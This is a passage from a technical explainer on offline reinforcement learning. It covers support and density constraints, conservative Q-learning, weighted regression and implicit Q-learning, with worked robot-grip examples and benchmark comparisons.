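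They also prove that a density constraint limits how much the actor can improve on β. If the KL divergence from β is at most 2ε, the actor's return can exceed β's by no more than 2R√ε/(1−γ)², where R is the largest possible reward. If the log contains a few excellent actions among many bad ones, a tight limit on the divergence keeps the actor near the bad ones. But the theorem's bound is usually too loose to rule anything out. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, it does so only when the KL divergence is below about 0.00005. The coin toss between two grips, where a tight KL limit forces some bad choices, is better evidence that the limit on improvement matters.

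Mao and colleagues designed ANQ to avoid this ceiling without modelling β. ANQ trains a network to find a better action within a certain radius of each recorded one. The radius is small around actions with a high advantage, which are already good, and larger around poor ones. The critic's targets use the best of these improved actions, and the actor learns to copy them, with more weight on those the critic rates higher.

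With enough data, the neighbourhoods together approximate the support of β. But the number of samples the theorem needs rises steeply with the number of joints. For an action with six dimensions, halving the radius requires at least 64 times as many samples. The theorem also assumes that all the samples come from the same state, which is almost never true of a log of continuous movement. In practice, the method depends on the networks to generalize between similar states.

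Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, connect several of these constraints with a single setting λ. Their ideal policy gives each action a probability proportional to

β(a|s)^(λ/τ) · exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

where τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the policy favours high values. At λ = 0, β's probabilities drop out, and the only remaining limit is that training uses recorded actions. At λ = τ, the formula gives the solution of a KL-penalized problem. At much larger values, the policy mostly imitates β's commonest actions.

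The grip example shows how much the setting matters. Suppose τ = 0.1 and the critic values the top grip 0.5 higher than the side grip:

| λ | Type of constraint | Probability of the top grip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Support | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | KL | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | Between KL and imitation | 1.5% |

λ = 0 gives the best policy if the critic is right about the top grip, but λ = 0.2 is the safest if the critic has overrated a grip with ten records behind it. Han and colleagues' algorithm, ACPO, adjusts λ during training. It raises λ when the actor's actions become too improbable under β and lowers it when they are more probable than necessary. In their experiments, λ often rose early, when the critic was least reliable, and fell later. The rule uses only the probability of the actions, so it doesn't measure whether the critic's values have become accurate.

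### Results on benchmarks

*Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chae, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible model of β. This flow model turns random noise into realistic actions through a series of small steps, and it can also calculate the probability of any action. The method, FAC, penalizes the actor for moving away from the flow model's actions. It also lowers the critic's values for actions that the flow model considers improbable, so FAC's scores reflect both safeguards.

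The table lists two total D4RL scores, one for nine locomotion datasets and one for six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze. An expert would score about 900 in total on the locomotion datasets, and succeeding in every AntMaze attempt would give a total of 600.

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 466.7 | 91.6 | Wu and colleagues |
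| BEAR | 308.8 | 142.0 | Mao and colleagues |
| BCQ | 602.0 | 142.8 | Gao and colleagues |
| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 120.2 | Wu and colleagues |
| SPOT | 773.0 | 359.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| FAC | 794.1 | 543.0 | Chae and colleagues |
| ACPO | 802.7 | 432.0 | Han and colleagues |
| ANQ | 808.2 | 441.6 | Mao and colleagues |
| OSC | 818.2 | 374.3 | Gao and colleagues |

AntMaze separates the methods more clearly. Few of the recorded journeys lead from the start to the goal, so the robot has to combine parts of different ones. BCQ, BEAR and TD3+BC almost never succeed in the medium and large mazes.

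Small gaps in the table mean little, because the same method can score differently in different papers. BCQ's locomotion total, for example, is 647.9 in Mao and colleagues' comparison. Wu and colleagues also chose SPOT's λ by trying several values in the simulator, which someone with only a fixed log could not do. Scores also depend on the base algorithm as well as the constraint. When they added the same penalty to SAC instead of TD3, the method did poorly on AntMaze.

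Improving on the data is harder in NeoRL2, a benchmark of seven tasks that imitate practical problems such as industrial control, nuclear fusion and diabetes treatment. Han and colleagues report that the recorded behaviour scores 426.2 in total, behaviour cloning 435.0, TD3+BC 448.6 and ACPO 512.2. But all eight methods they compare do worse than the recorded behaviour on one task, a version of HalfCheetah with safety limits.

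### When the model of the data is wrong

Most of these methods depend on a learned model of β, which can make mistakes. With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah after 750,000 training steps. In 2019, Fujimoto and colleagues thought the generative model might have produced out-of-distribution actions, which BCQ would then have treated as safe.

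Chae and colleagues tested several models on a known behaviour policy that chose points from four separate clusters. A single bell curve peaked in the empty space between the clusters. A VAE found all four but also produced a noticeable number of points outside them. A diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step, produced realistic points with 50 steps, but its probability estimates barely differed between the clusters and the gaps. The flow model did well at both producing realistic points and estimating their probability.

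No single model of the recorded actions works best on all robot datasets. Wu and colleagues found that SPOT did worse with a bell curve than with a VAE, especially on AntMaze and on data that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. Han and colleagues found little difference on most locomotion datasets, but the VAE was clearly worse on two Walker2d datasets. To find out why, they added noise to recorded actions and compared the probabilities that the two models gave the results. The VAE still gave many of the distorted actions a fairly high probability, so the constraint did little to keep the actor away from them.

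Errors in the estimated probability can do more harm when the constraint is more exact. SPOT's penalty changes gradually, so a small error changes it only slightly. OSC's penalty changes abruptly at the edge of the support, where a small error can leave a forbidden action unpenalized. Gao and colleagues found that OSC did poorly in many environments with a VAE and needed a diffusion model for its best results. That is somewhat surprising, because the diffusion model estimated probabilities badly in Chae and colleagues' test. OSC's scores show that its estimate was good enough for those datasets, but it may still have located the edge of the support incorrectly.

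The actor also makes these errors matter more than their average size suggests. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's errors for them have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then about 3.2 too high on average. If a model of β correctly rejects 99% of these actions, ten remain, and the highest estimate is still about 1.5 too high, roughly half the original overestimate. SPOT's training objective also pushes the actor toward the model's mistakes, because it rewards any action whose probability the model overestimates.

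Chae and colleagues observed a related problem in FQL, an earlier method that keeps its actor close to a flow model but does not lower the critic's values elsewhere. In each state, they drew between 1 and 50 actions from the trained actor and took the one with the highest critic value. FQL's performance fell as the number of candidates rose, while FAC's stayed steady, so even an actor close to a good model of β produced actions that FQL's critic overrated. On 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark, FAC averages 60.3 and FQL 43.6.

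ANQ avoids modelling β by measuring distance from the recorded actions. Mao and colleagues tested it on mixtures of expert and random data, and on AntMaze data with some records removed. It generally did better than SPOT, and its lead grew as expert examples became rarer or the dataset smaller. But distance is only a rough guide to whether an action is safe. Enlarging the neighbourhoods first improved performance and then reduced it, and in some runs the critic's values diverged.

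## How does conservative Q-learning make the critic cautious?

Most explicit constraints act on the actor and leave the critic's errors in place. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead. The actor trains as usual and may choose any action, but the critic learns lower values for actions that the actor takes more often than the behaviour policy did. The actor then has a reason to choose an unfamiliar action only if it looks much better than the recorded ones. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method a year after BEAR, which has the same lead author.

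### The penalty in the critic's training

An ordinary critic minimizes the Bellman error, the squared difference between Q(s,a) and its Bellman target, averaged over the records. CQL adds a second term to this loss:

½ · average of [Q(s,a) − target]² + α · [average Q over the actor's actions − average Q over recorded actions]

All the averages use states from the dataset. The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. When the actor exploits the critic's errors, its actions score higher than the recorded ones, so the bracket is large and positive. Training shrinks it by pushing the values of the actor's actions down and those of recorded actions up. If the actor chooses an action as often as it appears in the dataset, the two pushes cancel.

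CQL doesn't need a model of β, because it computes one average from actions sampled from the actor and the other from actions in the log. It therefore avoids the errors that a generative model of the data can introduce.

### What happens to each action's value

The effect is easiest to calculate when the critic is a table. Within one state, the part of the loss that depends on a single action is

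½β(a|s)[Q(s,a) − y]² + α[π(a|s) − β(a|s)]Q(s,a)

where y is the action's average Bellman target. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to Q(s,a) is zero:

β(a|s)[Q(s,a) − y] + α[π(a|s) − β(a|s)] = 0

Solving for the value gives

Q(s,a) = y − α[π(a|s) − β(a|s)]/β(a|s) = y − α[π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1]

The density ratio therefore determines how much the critic's estimate of an action's value changes. The estimate falls by α if the actor takes the action twice as often as β did, and by 9α if the actor takes it ten times as often. It rises by α if the actor has stopped taking the action.

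Averaging these changes over the actor's choices gives the fall in its expected value, α Σ π(π/β − 1). The corresponding average over β's choices, Σ β(π/β − 1), is always zero, so subtracting it leaves the total unchanged:

Σ π(π/β − 1) = Σ (π − β)(π/β − 1) = Σ β(π/β − 1)²

The last expression is the χ² divergence between the actor and the behaviour policy, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) also notes. Each round of training lowers the actor's expected value by α times this divergence.

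Suppose the robot arm's log holds 900 side grips and 100 top grips, and the actor has reversed the proportions:

| Grip | β | π | Density ratio | Change in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | +0.89α |
| Top | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | −8α |

The actor's expected value falls by 7.11α (0.1 × 0.89α − 0.9 × 8α). With α = 0.05 and targets of 0.9 for the top grip and 0.7 for the side grip, the critic's estimates become 0.50 for the top grip and 0.74 for the side grip. The side grip now scores higher, so the actor moves back toward it, which shrinks the penalty on the top grip.

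The actor need not go all the way back. Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest penalized value maximizes its return, as estimated from the data, minus α times the χ² divergence in the states it visits. If only this one decision matters, that policy uses the top grip 28% of the time. With α = 0.01 it would use that grip every time, and with α = 0.5 only 12% of the time. A support constraint that permits the top grip would let the actor use it every time in all three cases. CQL doesn't explicitly constrain the actor, but its effect is more like a limit on density ratios than a limit on support.

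Bootstrapping spreads underestimation from state to state, just as it spreads overestimation. If the χ² divergence were 7.11 in every state of an endless task with γ = 0.99, the critic would underestimate the actor's value by 7.11α/(1 − 0.99), or 711α.

The formula does not apply to an action with no records. Such an action contributes nothing to the Bellman error, so nothing in the loss opposes the downward push. Its entry in the table keeps falling as long as the actor gives the action any probability.

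### What the lower-bound theorem covers

Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the critic's estimate of the actor's expected value is no higher than the true value in any state in the dataset:

Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a) ≤ V(s)

The theorem assumes that the critic is a table trained to convergence for one fixed actor, and that the log gives every action a nonzero probability in each recorded state. If the exact rewards and outcome probabilities are known, the bound holds for any α above zero. With a finite log, it holds with high probability if α is large enough to offset the sampling error.

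The required α falls as the number of records per state grows, but it rises as the actor approaches β, because the penalty contains the χ² divergence between the two, which shrinks. When the actor matches β exactly, the penalty is zero, so CQL does not lower the critic's estimate to offset a lucky run of successes in the log.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the bound applies to the average over the actor's choices, not to each action. In the grip example, the side grip ends up 0.89α above its target, so the critic may overrate it. Kumar and colleagues accept this to get a less pessimistic estimate. Dropping the average over recorded actions from the loss makes every Q-value a lower bound, but the actor's expected value in the example then falls by 8.11α instead of 7.11α.

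They compared critics' estimates with the returns that the trained actors really achieved on three Hopper datasets. A negative number means that the critic was too cautious:

| Source of the data | CQL | CQL without the recorded-action average | BEAR | Lowest of ten critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy | −7 | −157 | +4 | +1.1 trillion |
| Several policies from one training run | −11 | −23 | +1,399 | +8,920 |
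| Partly trained policy and expert | −43 | −151 | +66 | +320,000 |

Only the two CQL versions underestimated the return every time. The second version's extra caution reduced its actor's return to 1,028 on data from the partly trained policy, compared with 1,866 for standard CQL.

These critics were neural networks, which the main theorem doesn't cover. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear critics and to a simplified model of neural network training, but leave a full analysis of deep networks open. A lower bound also doesn't ensure good decisions. A critic that gives every action a value of minus one million satisfies the bound in any of these tasks, but it can't help the actor choose between actions.

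### The version used in practice

The actor's current actions may not include the ones that the critic overrates most. The main practical version of CQL therefore replaces the average over the actor's actions with a soft maximum over all actions:

α · [log Σ exp Q(s,a) − average Q over recorded actions]

If three actions have values of 1, 1 and 5, the log-sum-exp is 5.04, close to the highest value. Minimizing it pushes each action's value down in proportion to exp Q(s,a), so about 96% of the push falls on the third action. The penalty therefore pushes down an overrated action's value before the actor has learned to choose that action.

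Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound for this version too, provided that the actor's action probabilities stay nearly proportional to exp Q(s,a). This requires the actor to change slowly, so they set its learning rate to a tenth of the critic's.

A program can calculate the sum exactly when the list of actions is short. For continuous movements, Kumar and colleagues estimate it from ten random actions and ten of the actor's own. This estimate becomes noisy when there are many joints. A variant that replaces the random actions with a weighting based on the previous actor did better on several tasks with a 24-joint robotic hand.

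### The results in 2020

CQL's lead was largest on data that mixed good and bad behaviour. The locomotion and AntMaze comparisons below include behaviour cloning, SAC, BEAR and BRAC, which also keeps the actor close to β. The Atari comparison is with two variants of deep Q-learning, using 1% of the records from a DQN agent's training.

| Data | CQL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 79.2 | 81.3 |
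| Walker2d, random and expert | 91.1 | 2.7 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 110.5 | 11.1 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 92.5 | 53.0 |
| AntMaze, total of six datasets | 303.6 | 142.0 |
| Breakout, 1% of records | 61.1 | 11.0 |
| Q*bert, 1% of records | 14,012 | 384 |

Other methods have beaten CQL on some tasks. When trained on 10% of the Atari data, CQL scored slightly lower than another method on Seaquest and Asterix. On one of the robotic hand datasets, it scored 39.2, compared with 56.9 for behaviour cloning. Later methods, including FAC, have also outperformed it on AntMaze.

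Another of the 2020 experiments shows why it can help to correct the critic as well as the actor. During training on expert Hopper data, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's value for each recorded action with its highest value among randomly chosen actions. With BEAR, the highest random-action value exceeded the expert action's value, the gap grew as training continued, and the actor's performance eventually deteriorated. With CQL, the recorded action generally had the higher value, and the actor's performance did not decline in this way.

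### What too much caution costs

The penalty has to be strong enough to stop the actor from exploiting errors, but weak enough that the critic still reflects real differences in value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for a fixed α. Alternatively, α can be adjusted during training, rising when the bracketed gap exceeds a chosen target τ and falling otherwise. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, adjusting α this way increased the success rate on one of the large AntMaze datasets from 2% to 15%.

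The automatic version adjusts α but still requires choosing τ, which is also difficult. With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the critic's values fell to around minus one million. With τ = 10, values on some human demonstrations climbed above one million, while τ = 5 kept them low. Kumar and colleagues chose τ by looking at the critic's values for recorded actions, which requires no simulator. This check can reveal runaway values, but not whether the critic ranks the actions correctly.

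CQL also performs poorly when good behaviour is rare in the log. Zhang and colleagues mixed random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, keeping the total at a million records, and found that CQL's performance fell as they raised the random share from 50% to 90%. The penalty may be one reason. In the tabular formula, an actor that always takes a good action incurs a penalty of α if that action makes up half the records in a state, but 9α if it makes up a tenth. However, the penalty doesn't account for the whole fall, because almost any method would do worse with fewer expert records. Zhang and colleagues got better results from the same kind of mixture by tightening the lower bound, which brings the critic's estimates closer to the true values, and by training more often on rare kinds of record. Because they combined these changes, their results don't isolate the effect of the penalty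 either.

In August 2026, Lin and colleagues tested whether the α that keeps the actor nearest the data also gives the best decisions. They trained CQL with different values of α on Cube Double, an OGBench task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. They kept the actor's training objective the same, so α could affect the actor only through the critic. As in their comparison of three actors, they measured drift by counting actions outside a region meant to contain 95% of a pure copier's actions. This time they sampled 1,000 actions in each of 32 recorded situations, and repeated the measurement five times with new situations.

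The fewest actions fell outside the region at α = 2, but the success rate peaked at α = 10. With a still stronger penalty, success declined and the actor came no closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that an extreme penalty lowers values broadly and compresses their range, so the critic distinguishes less between actions, including between familiar and unfamiliar ones. This plausibly explains the decline above α = 10, though they did not measure the range of the values. It doesn't explain why success was higher at 10 than at 2. Some of the actions outside the region may have been good, or the region may have been misleading, since it reduces each action to two dimensions. The result also comes from a single task.

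The critic can lose its ability to tell good actions from bad ones even if its values spread out. In the tabular formula, a density ratio of 9 subtracts 8α from an action's value, while no return in the cup task exceeds 1. With α = 1, the ranking would mostly reflect how often β took each action. *RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) illustrates a related problem with a toy example in which actions are points in a square. Actions inside a central circle succeed, and the log contains both successes and failures. CQL raises the value of recorded actions whether they succeeded or failed. Its values became orders of magnitude larger than those of the other methods, but from many starting points the slope of the critic led to recorded failures.

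### Recent repairs

In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) keep CQL's penalty but build the critic's targets from up to five recorded steps. The critic then estimates the value of a policy that follows β part of the time and the actor the rest. Because these values are already weighted toward recorded behaviour, the actor's unfamiliar actions affect them less, and a weaker penalty is sufficient.

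Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, scores a total of 1,252.1 on 15 locomotion datasets, compared with 1,010.2 for CQL. On AntMaze, CPQL totals 397.6 and CQL 303.6. CPQL's scores on Walker2d also varied less with α than CQL's did. Kim and Oh warn that the longer targets can hurt performance when the recorded behaviour is poor.

Another approach is to limit the penalty. Choi and Xu describe Cal-QL, which stops pushing an action's value down once it reaches the value of a reference policy. This keeps values from falling indefinitely, but Cal-QL still trains the critic to rate every recorded action above the alternatives. Their own method, RankQ, replaces the penalty with a ranking. The critic learns to rate a successful recorded action above a slightly altered copy, that copy above a more heavily altered one, and both above a random action. It learns to rate a failed action only above random ones.

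Choi and Xu tested RankQ on a robot policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The policy trained on 200 of its own attempts and then practised 800 more times in simulation. RankQ's success rate beat the next best method's by 9.5, 64.3 and 40.7 percentage points on three tasks, while CQL and Cal-QL made little progress. Restricting CQL's preference to successful actions did not close the gap on the cube-stacking task.

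With more data, RankQ's advantage over Cal-QL shrank to 13.7 points in simulation. On a real robot, the best RankQ policy stacked the cubes in 64 of 72 attempts and the Cal-QL policy in 61. All these policies were trained further online after their offline training, so the experiments don't show how well RankQ would work from a fixed log alone.

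## How does weighted regression limit the actor?

CQL lowers the critic's values for unfamiliar actions, but its actor still searches for the action with the highest value. With weighted regression, the actor instead learns only to copy recorded actions, with more weight on those whose values from the critic are above average.

### From a KL penalty to weighted copying

The method starts from a trade-off in each state. The actor should have a high expected advantage, but it pays a price λ for its KL divergence from the behaviour policy β. The best policy maximizes

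Σ π(a|s)A(s,a) − λ Σ π(a|s) ln[π(a|s)/β(a|s)]

At the maximum, the slope with respect to each probability π(a|s) equals a constant c, which is the same for all actions in the state because the probabilities must add up to 1:

A(s,a) − λ ln[π(a|s)/β(a|s)] − λ = c

The logarithm of the density ratio is therefore A(s,a)/λ plus a constant, which gives

π*(a|s) = β(a|s) · exp(A(s,a)/λ) / Z(s)

Here Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of the recorded grips are side grips and 10% are top grips, and the critic gives them values of 0.7 and 0.9. The top grip's share then depends on λ:

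| λ | Probability of the top grip |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.02 | 99.96% |

An action that β never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its advantage. The exact solution therefore never leaves the support of β, but with a small λ it can put almost all its probability on an action that β rarely takes.

The formula contains β, which is usually unknown. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, avoid having to model it. They fit a neural network π to the ideal policy π* by minimizing the KL divergence of π* from π. This is the same as maximizing the average of log π(a|s) over actions drawn from π*. Since π* is β multiplied by a weight, and the recorded actions are already draws from β, the actor can maximize a weighted average over the dataset:

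average of exp(A(s,a)/λ) · log π(a|s)

If all the weights are equal, weighted regression is behaviour cloning. With λ = 0.1, an action with an advantage of +0.2 gets a weight of 7.4, an average action gets 1, and an action with an advantage of −0.2 gets 0.14.

The regression leaves out Z(s). *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) explains that this changes the weight of each state but not the relative weights of actions within a state. In the paper's experiments with a simulated robotic hand, estimating Z(s) from ten sampled actions reduced the success rate from 95% to 0% for opening a door and from 54% to 0% for moving an object.

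Another approximation is that the derivation averages over states in the dataset, although a new actor may visit different ones. Peng and colleagues note that this is accurate only while the actor stays close to β, which is why the problem includes the KL limit.

### Where the advantage comes from

The main versions of weighted regression differ in how they estimate the advantage:

| Method | Estimated advantage of a recorded action | Do the critic's targets use the actor's own actions? |
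|---|---|---|
| AWR (Peng and colleagues) | Return that followed it, minus V(s) | No |
| AWAC (Nair and colleagues) | Q(s,a) minus the average Q of the actor's actions | Yes |
| CRR (Wang and colleagues) | As in AWAC, or minus the highest Q among a few of the actor's actions | Yes |

AWR doesn't need a Q function. In its simplest form, it adds up the rewards that followed each recorded action and subtracts the average return from that state. This avoids estimating the value of unrecorded actions, but a single return depends partly on chance.

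Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, use a two-armed slot machine to illustrate the problem. One arm pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first arm. The average payment across all recorded pulls is 0.63, so a lucky pull of the first arm has an estimated advantage of 0.37, compared with 0.27 for every pull of the better arm. With λ = 0.1, AWR chooses the worse arm 73% of the time. Lowering λ makes it choose that arm more often, because the lucky pulls get even more weight relative to the others. An accurate Q function would value the first arm at its average payment of 0.5, and the same regression would then choose the better arm 96% of the time.

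AWAC and CRR therefore learn Q by bootstrapping, so their critics' training no longer uses only recorded actions. The targets include the critic's values for actions the actor would take next, some of which may be out of distribution. The copying loss reduces this risk by keeping the actor near the data.

CRR can also use a simpler weight, which is 1 if the estimated advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. This filter did better than exponential weights on several easy tasks, where a few good actions were enough to learn from. On Humanoid Run, a harder task, it kept only 10–12% of the recorded actions and scored 412, compared with 586 for exponential weights. A stricter filter kept 2–5% and scored 226.

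Wang and colleagues also compared CRR with D4PG, an actor-critic method that uses the same kind of critic but trains its actor to maximize the critic's value:

| Task | Behaviour cloning | D4PG | CRR, exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 417 | 939 | 901 |
| Humanoid Run | 382 | 1 | 586 |
| Humanoid Corridor | 220 | 4 | 918 |
| Rodent Gaps | 463 | 176 | 957 |

D4PG did slightly better on the simple walker but failed completely on the humanoids, whose many additional joints give the actor more ways to choose actions outside the data. The two methods also differed in network size and in how they computed targets, but that is unlikely to explain a score of 4 against 918.

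### How long-term consequences reach the actor

The actor's loss compares the actor's choice with the recorded action, separately for each record. It includes no reward, next state or later action, so the actor learns about an action's long-term effects only through the weight.

Suppose half the recorded grips are side grips and half are top grips. Neither earns an immediate reward, but the critic gives the next state a value of 0.8 after a side grip and 0.6 after a top grip. With γ = 0.9, the two grips have Q-values of 0.72 and 0.54, so their advantages are +0.09 and −0.09. With λ = 0.1, their weights are 2.46 and 0.41, and the actor learns to grip from the side 86% of the time. A grip's effect on the later lift enters the actor's loss for that grip only through these weights.

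An error in the value of the next state reaches the actor in the same way, so a flawed critic can still make the actor copy the wrong records. But the error has a narrower effect than in ordinary actor-critic training, where the actor follows the slope of the critic's values and an error can lead it toward an action nobody has tried. With a short list of possible actions, an error in the weights can only change how often the actor chooses each recorded action.

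Sometimes the rewards are estimates too. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) describes training CRR on rewards from a learned reward model. A mistake in the reward model enters the critic's targets, spreads to earlier states through bootstrapping, and then changes the weights on recorded actions.

How well the weights reflect long-term outcomes depends on how the critic is trained. AWR's returns measure what happened when the behaviour policy continued after an action, so on a fixed dataset AWR improves on that policy only once. *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues, 2023) describes such one-step methods as simple and stable but limited in the performance they can eventually reach. It also proves that, under assumptions such as deterministic outcomes, many rounds of training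 with a penalized critic give the same policy as one-step learning when the penalty's coefficient is 1. The paper's experiments with CQL suggest that this connection is also useful in practice, so CQL's more complex training does not always produce a better actor than one-step learning.

### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, a method designed to train a critic that supports planning over many steps. IQL is "in-sample", meaning that it evaluates the critic only at state-action pairs in the dataset.

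A simple in-sample critic uses the recorded next action in its target, r + γQ(s',a'). This gives the value of the behaviour policy, including its mistakes. IQL instead approximates the value of the best recorded action in the next state, using a statistic called an expectile.

An ordinary average minimizes the squared distance to all the values. An expectile does the same, but gives weight τ to values above it and 1 − τ to values below it. Suppose three equally common actions have Q-values of 0, 1 and 2. For τ of at least 0.5, the expectile m lies between 1 and 2, where the upward and downward pulls balance:

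τ(2 − m) = (1 − τ)[(m − 0) + (m − 1)]

The solution is m = (1 + τ)/(2 − τ):

| τ | Expectile of 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.73 |
| 0.99 | 1.97 |

As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the highest value. IQL uses this in three steps:

1. It trains V(s) toward the τ-expectile of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions.
2. It trains Q(s,a) toward r + γV(s') with an ordinary squared error, which averages over the possible next states.
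3. It trains the actor by weighted regression, with weights exp([Q(s,a) − V(s)]/λ).

The first two steps are separate because lucky outcomes raise an expectile just as good actions do. A quick lift succeeds 40% of the time, and its results are recorded as ones and zeros. Their expectile at τ = 0.9 is 0.86, more than double the true success rate. Averaging the results first gives the quick lift a Q-value of 0.4, so the expectile taken afterward reflects only differences between actions.

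Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best policy that uses only actions in β's support. The proof assumes both regressions are exact. In a log of continuous movement, the networks have to compare actions across similar states.

In IQL, the actor has no influence on the critic, so there is no feedback loop in which the actor moves toward an overestimated action and the critic then uses that action in its targets. V is the same for every action in a given state, so changing it does not alter the ratio between the actions' weights. A higher τ affects the actor's choices mainly by raising the Q-values of actions that lead to states with good options.

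Kostrikov and colleagues compared IQL with other methods on the D4RL benchmark, using the same nine locomotion and six AntMaze datasets as in the earlier totals:

| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 466.7 | 100.2 |
| AWAC | 450.7 | 107.7 |
| One-step method with weighted regression | 684.6 | 125.3 |
| CQL | 698.5 | 303.6 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.0 |

The one-step method nearly matches IQL on locomotion, where many of the recorded runs are already good. On the four medium and large mazes, it scores a total of 0.3 out of 400, compared with 228.3 for IQL. Both methods train their actors with weighted regression, so the gap comes mainly from the critic. IQL can combine parts of different runs, while the one-step critic values each position by what the behaviour policy usually did next.

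IQL needs a different expectile τ for each kind of task. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for AntMaze and 0.7 for locomotion. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that a high expectile reduced IQL's total return on the locomotion datasets by 16.2%. Leaving the rewards unscaled reduced it by 17.2%. Training the actor after the critic instead of alongside it reduced it by 16.3%, which is surprising because the actor has no influence on IQL's critic.

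One possible reason a high expectile does harm is that it gives more weight to overestimates. Suppose the three actions above are all truly worth 1, and the critic's errors are −1, 0 and +1. The average of the critic's estimates is correct, but their expectile at τ = 0.9 is 0.73 too high, and bootstrapping carries the excess to earlier states. IQL avoids errors at unrecorded actions, but the optimizer's curse still applies to the recorded ones.

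### Is the copying actor safer or only weaker?

In 2024, Park and colleagues tested how much a good critic helps an actor trained by weighted regression. They trained a critic, then used it to train actors with different rules, including AWR's weighted regression and DDPG+BC. DDPG+BC lets the actor follow the slope of the critic's values but adds a behaviour-cloning term, much as TD3+BC does. The study included 15,488 training runs across eight environments, with varying amounts of data.

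DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. The gap was largest on data from exploring agents, which contained varied but mostly poor actions. With an IQL critic, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR 99 on a walking task. In a simulated kitchen, the scores were 86 and 80. Giving the critic more data often helped DDPG+BC, while AWR's performance always depended heavily on how much data the actor had.

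Park and colleagues offer three explanations:

- **Limited range.** AWR's actions stay within the convex hull of the recorded ones, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If the recorded lifts in a state have speeds between 2 and 5 centimetres per second, no weighted average is faster than 5. DDPG+BC can try 6 if the critic's values rise in that direction.
- **Few effective samples.** With a small λ, a handful of records can dominate. If one record has a weight of e¹⁰ and 999 others have a weight of e², the single record makes up 75% of the total. On a small maze dataset, AWR with sharp weights fitted its training records well but did much worse on held-out ones.
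- **No negative weights.** Even a terrible action has a weight above zero. If every state in the log is unique, a flexible network can learn to reproduce each recorded action, good or bad, and the result is close to plain behaviour cloning.

Programmers often cap the largest weights, which helps with the second problem. IQL's cap of 100 would reduce the dominant record's share in the example from 75% to about 1.3%. But the cap also gives very good and exceptional actions the same weight.

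Because of its limited range, AWR misses the improvement if a lift at 6 centimetres per second really is better, but it avoids an accident if the critic has merely extended a trend past the speed at which the cup slips. Park and colleagues' results suggest that, on their tasks, the critics' slopes were usually informative enough to be worth following for a short distance. However, they tuned each method separately for every setting by trying it in the environment, so the results are weaker evidence of what happens when someone with only a fixed log tunes a method poorly.

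Kang and colleagues provide some evidence that copying dataset actions gives more consistent results. On the locomotion datasets, TD3+BC reached 737.8 at its best but averaged only 597.7 over the last part of training, while IQL and an improved CRR averaged 690.2 and 703.9 over the same period. On six tasks from another benchmark, RL Unplugged, IQL and CRR totaled 3,077 and 3,000, against 2,426 for TD3+BC. Kang and colleagues credit AWR-style training for this consistency. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the same six tasks a one-step method with the same kind of actor scored only 2,038, and SAC, which has no offline safeguard, scored 3,090.

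A poor critic can still hurt performance when the actor copies recorded actions. Kang and colleagues raised CRR's locomotion total from 525.2 to 702.3, mainly by using the lower of two critics' estimates and normalizing the signals inside the networks. The actor copied recorded actions in both versions.

The convex hull describes what the actor learns in recorded states, but it is a less secure boundary in new states, where the network has to extrapolate. When Park and colleagues let IQL agents practise further on six tasks, the actors often became more accurate only in the states they visited themselves, and not in states like the recorded ones. Lin and colleagues' weighted copier also took unusual actions more often than their actor trained to maximize the critic's value with a penalty. Some of those actions may have been in the data, since a copier with sharp weights concentrates on rare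 records that look good.

### Landing between two recorded actions

The convex hull also includes the gaps between recorded actions. Many actors choose actions from a single bell curve, and weighted regression centres that curve on the weighted average of the recorded actions. If the recorded movements pass an obstacle one metre to the left or one metre to the right, and the two groups have equal total weight, the actor heads straight for the obstacle. The same can happen with TD3+BC's squared-distance penalty.

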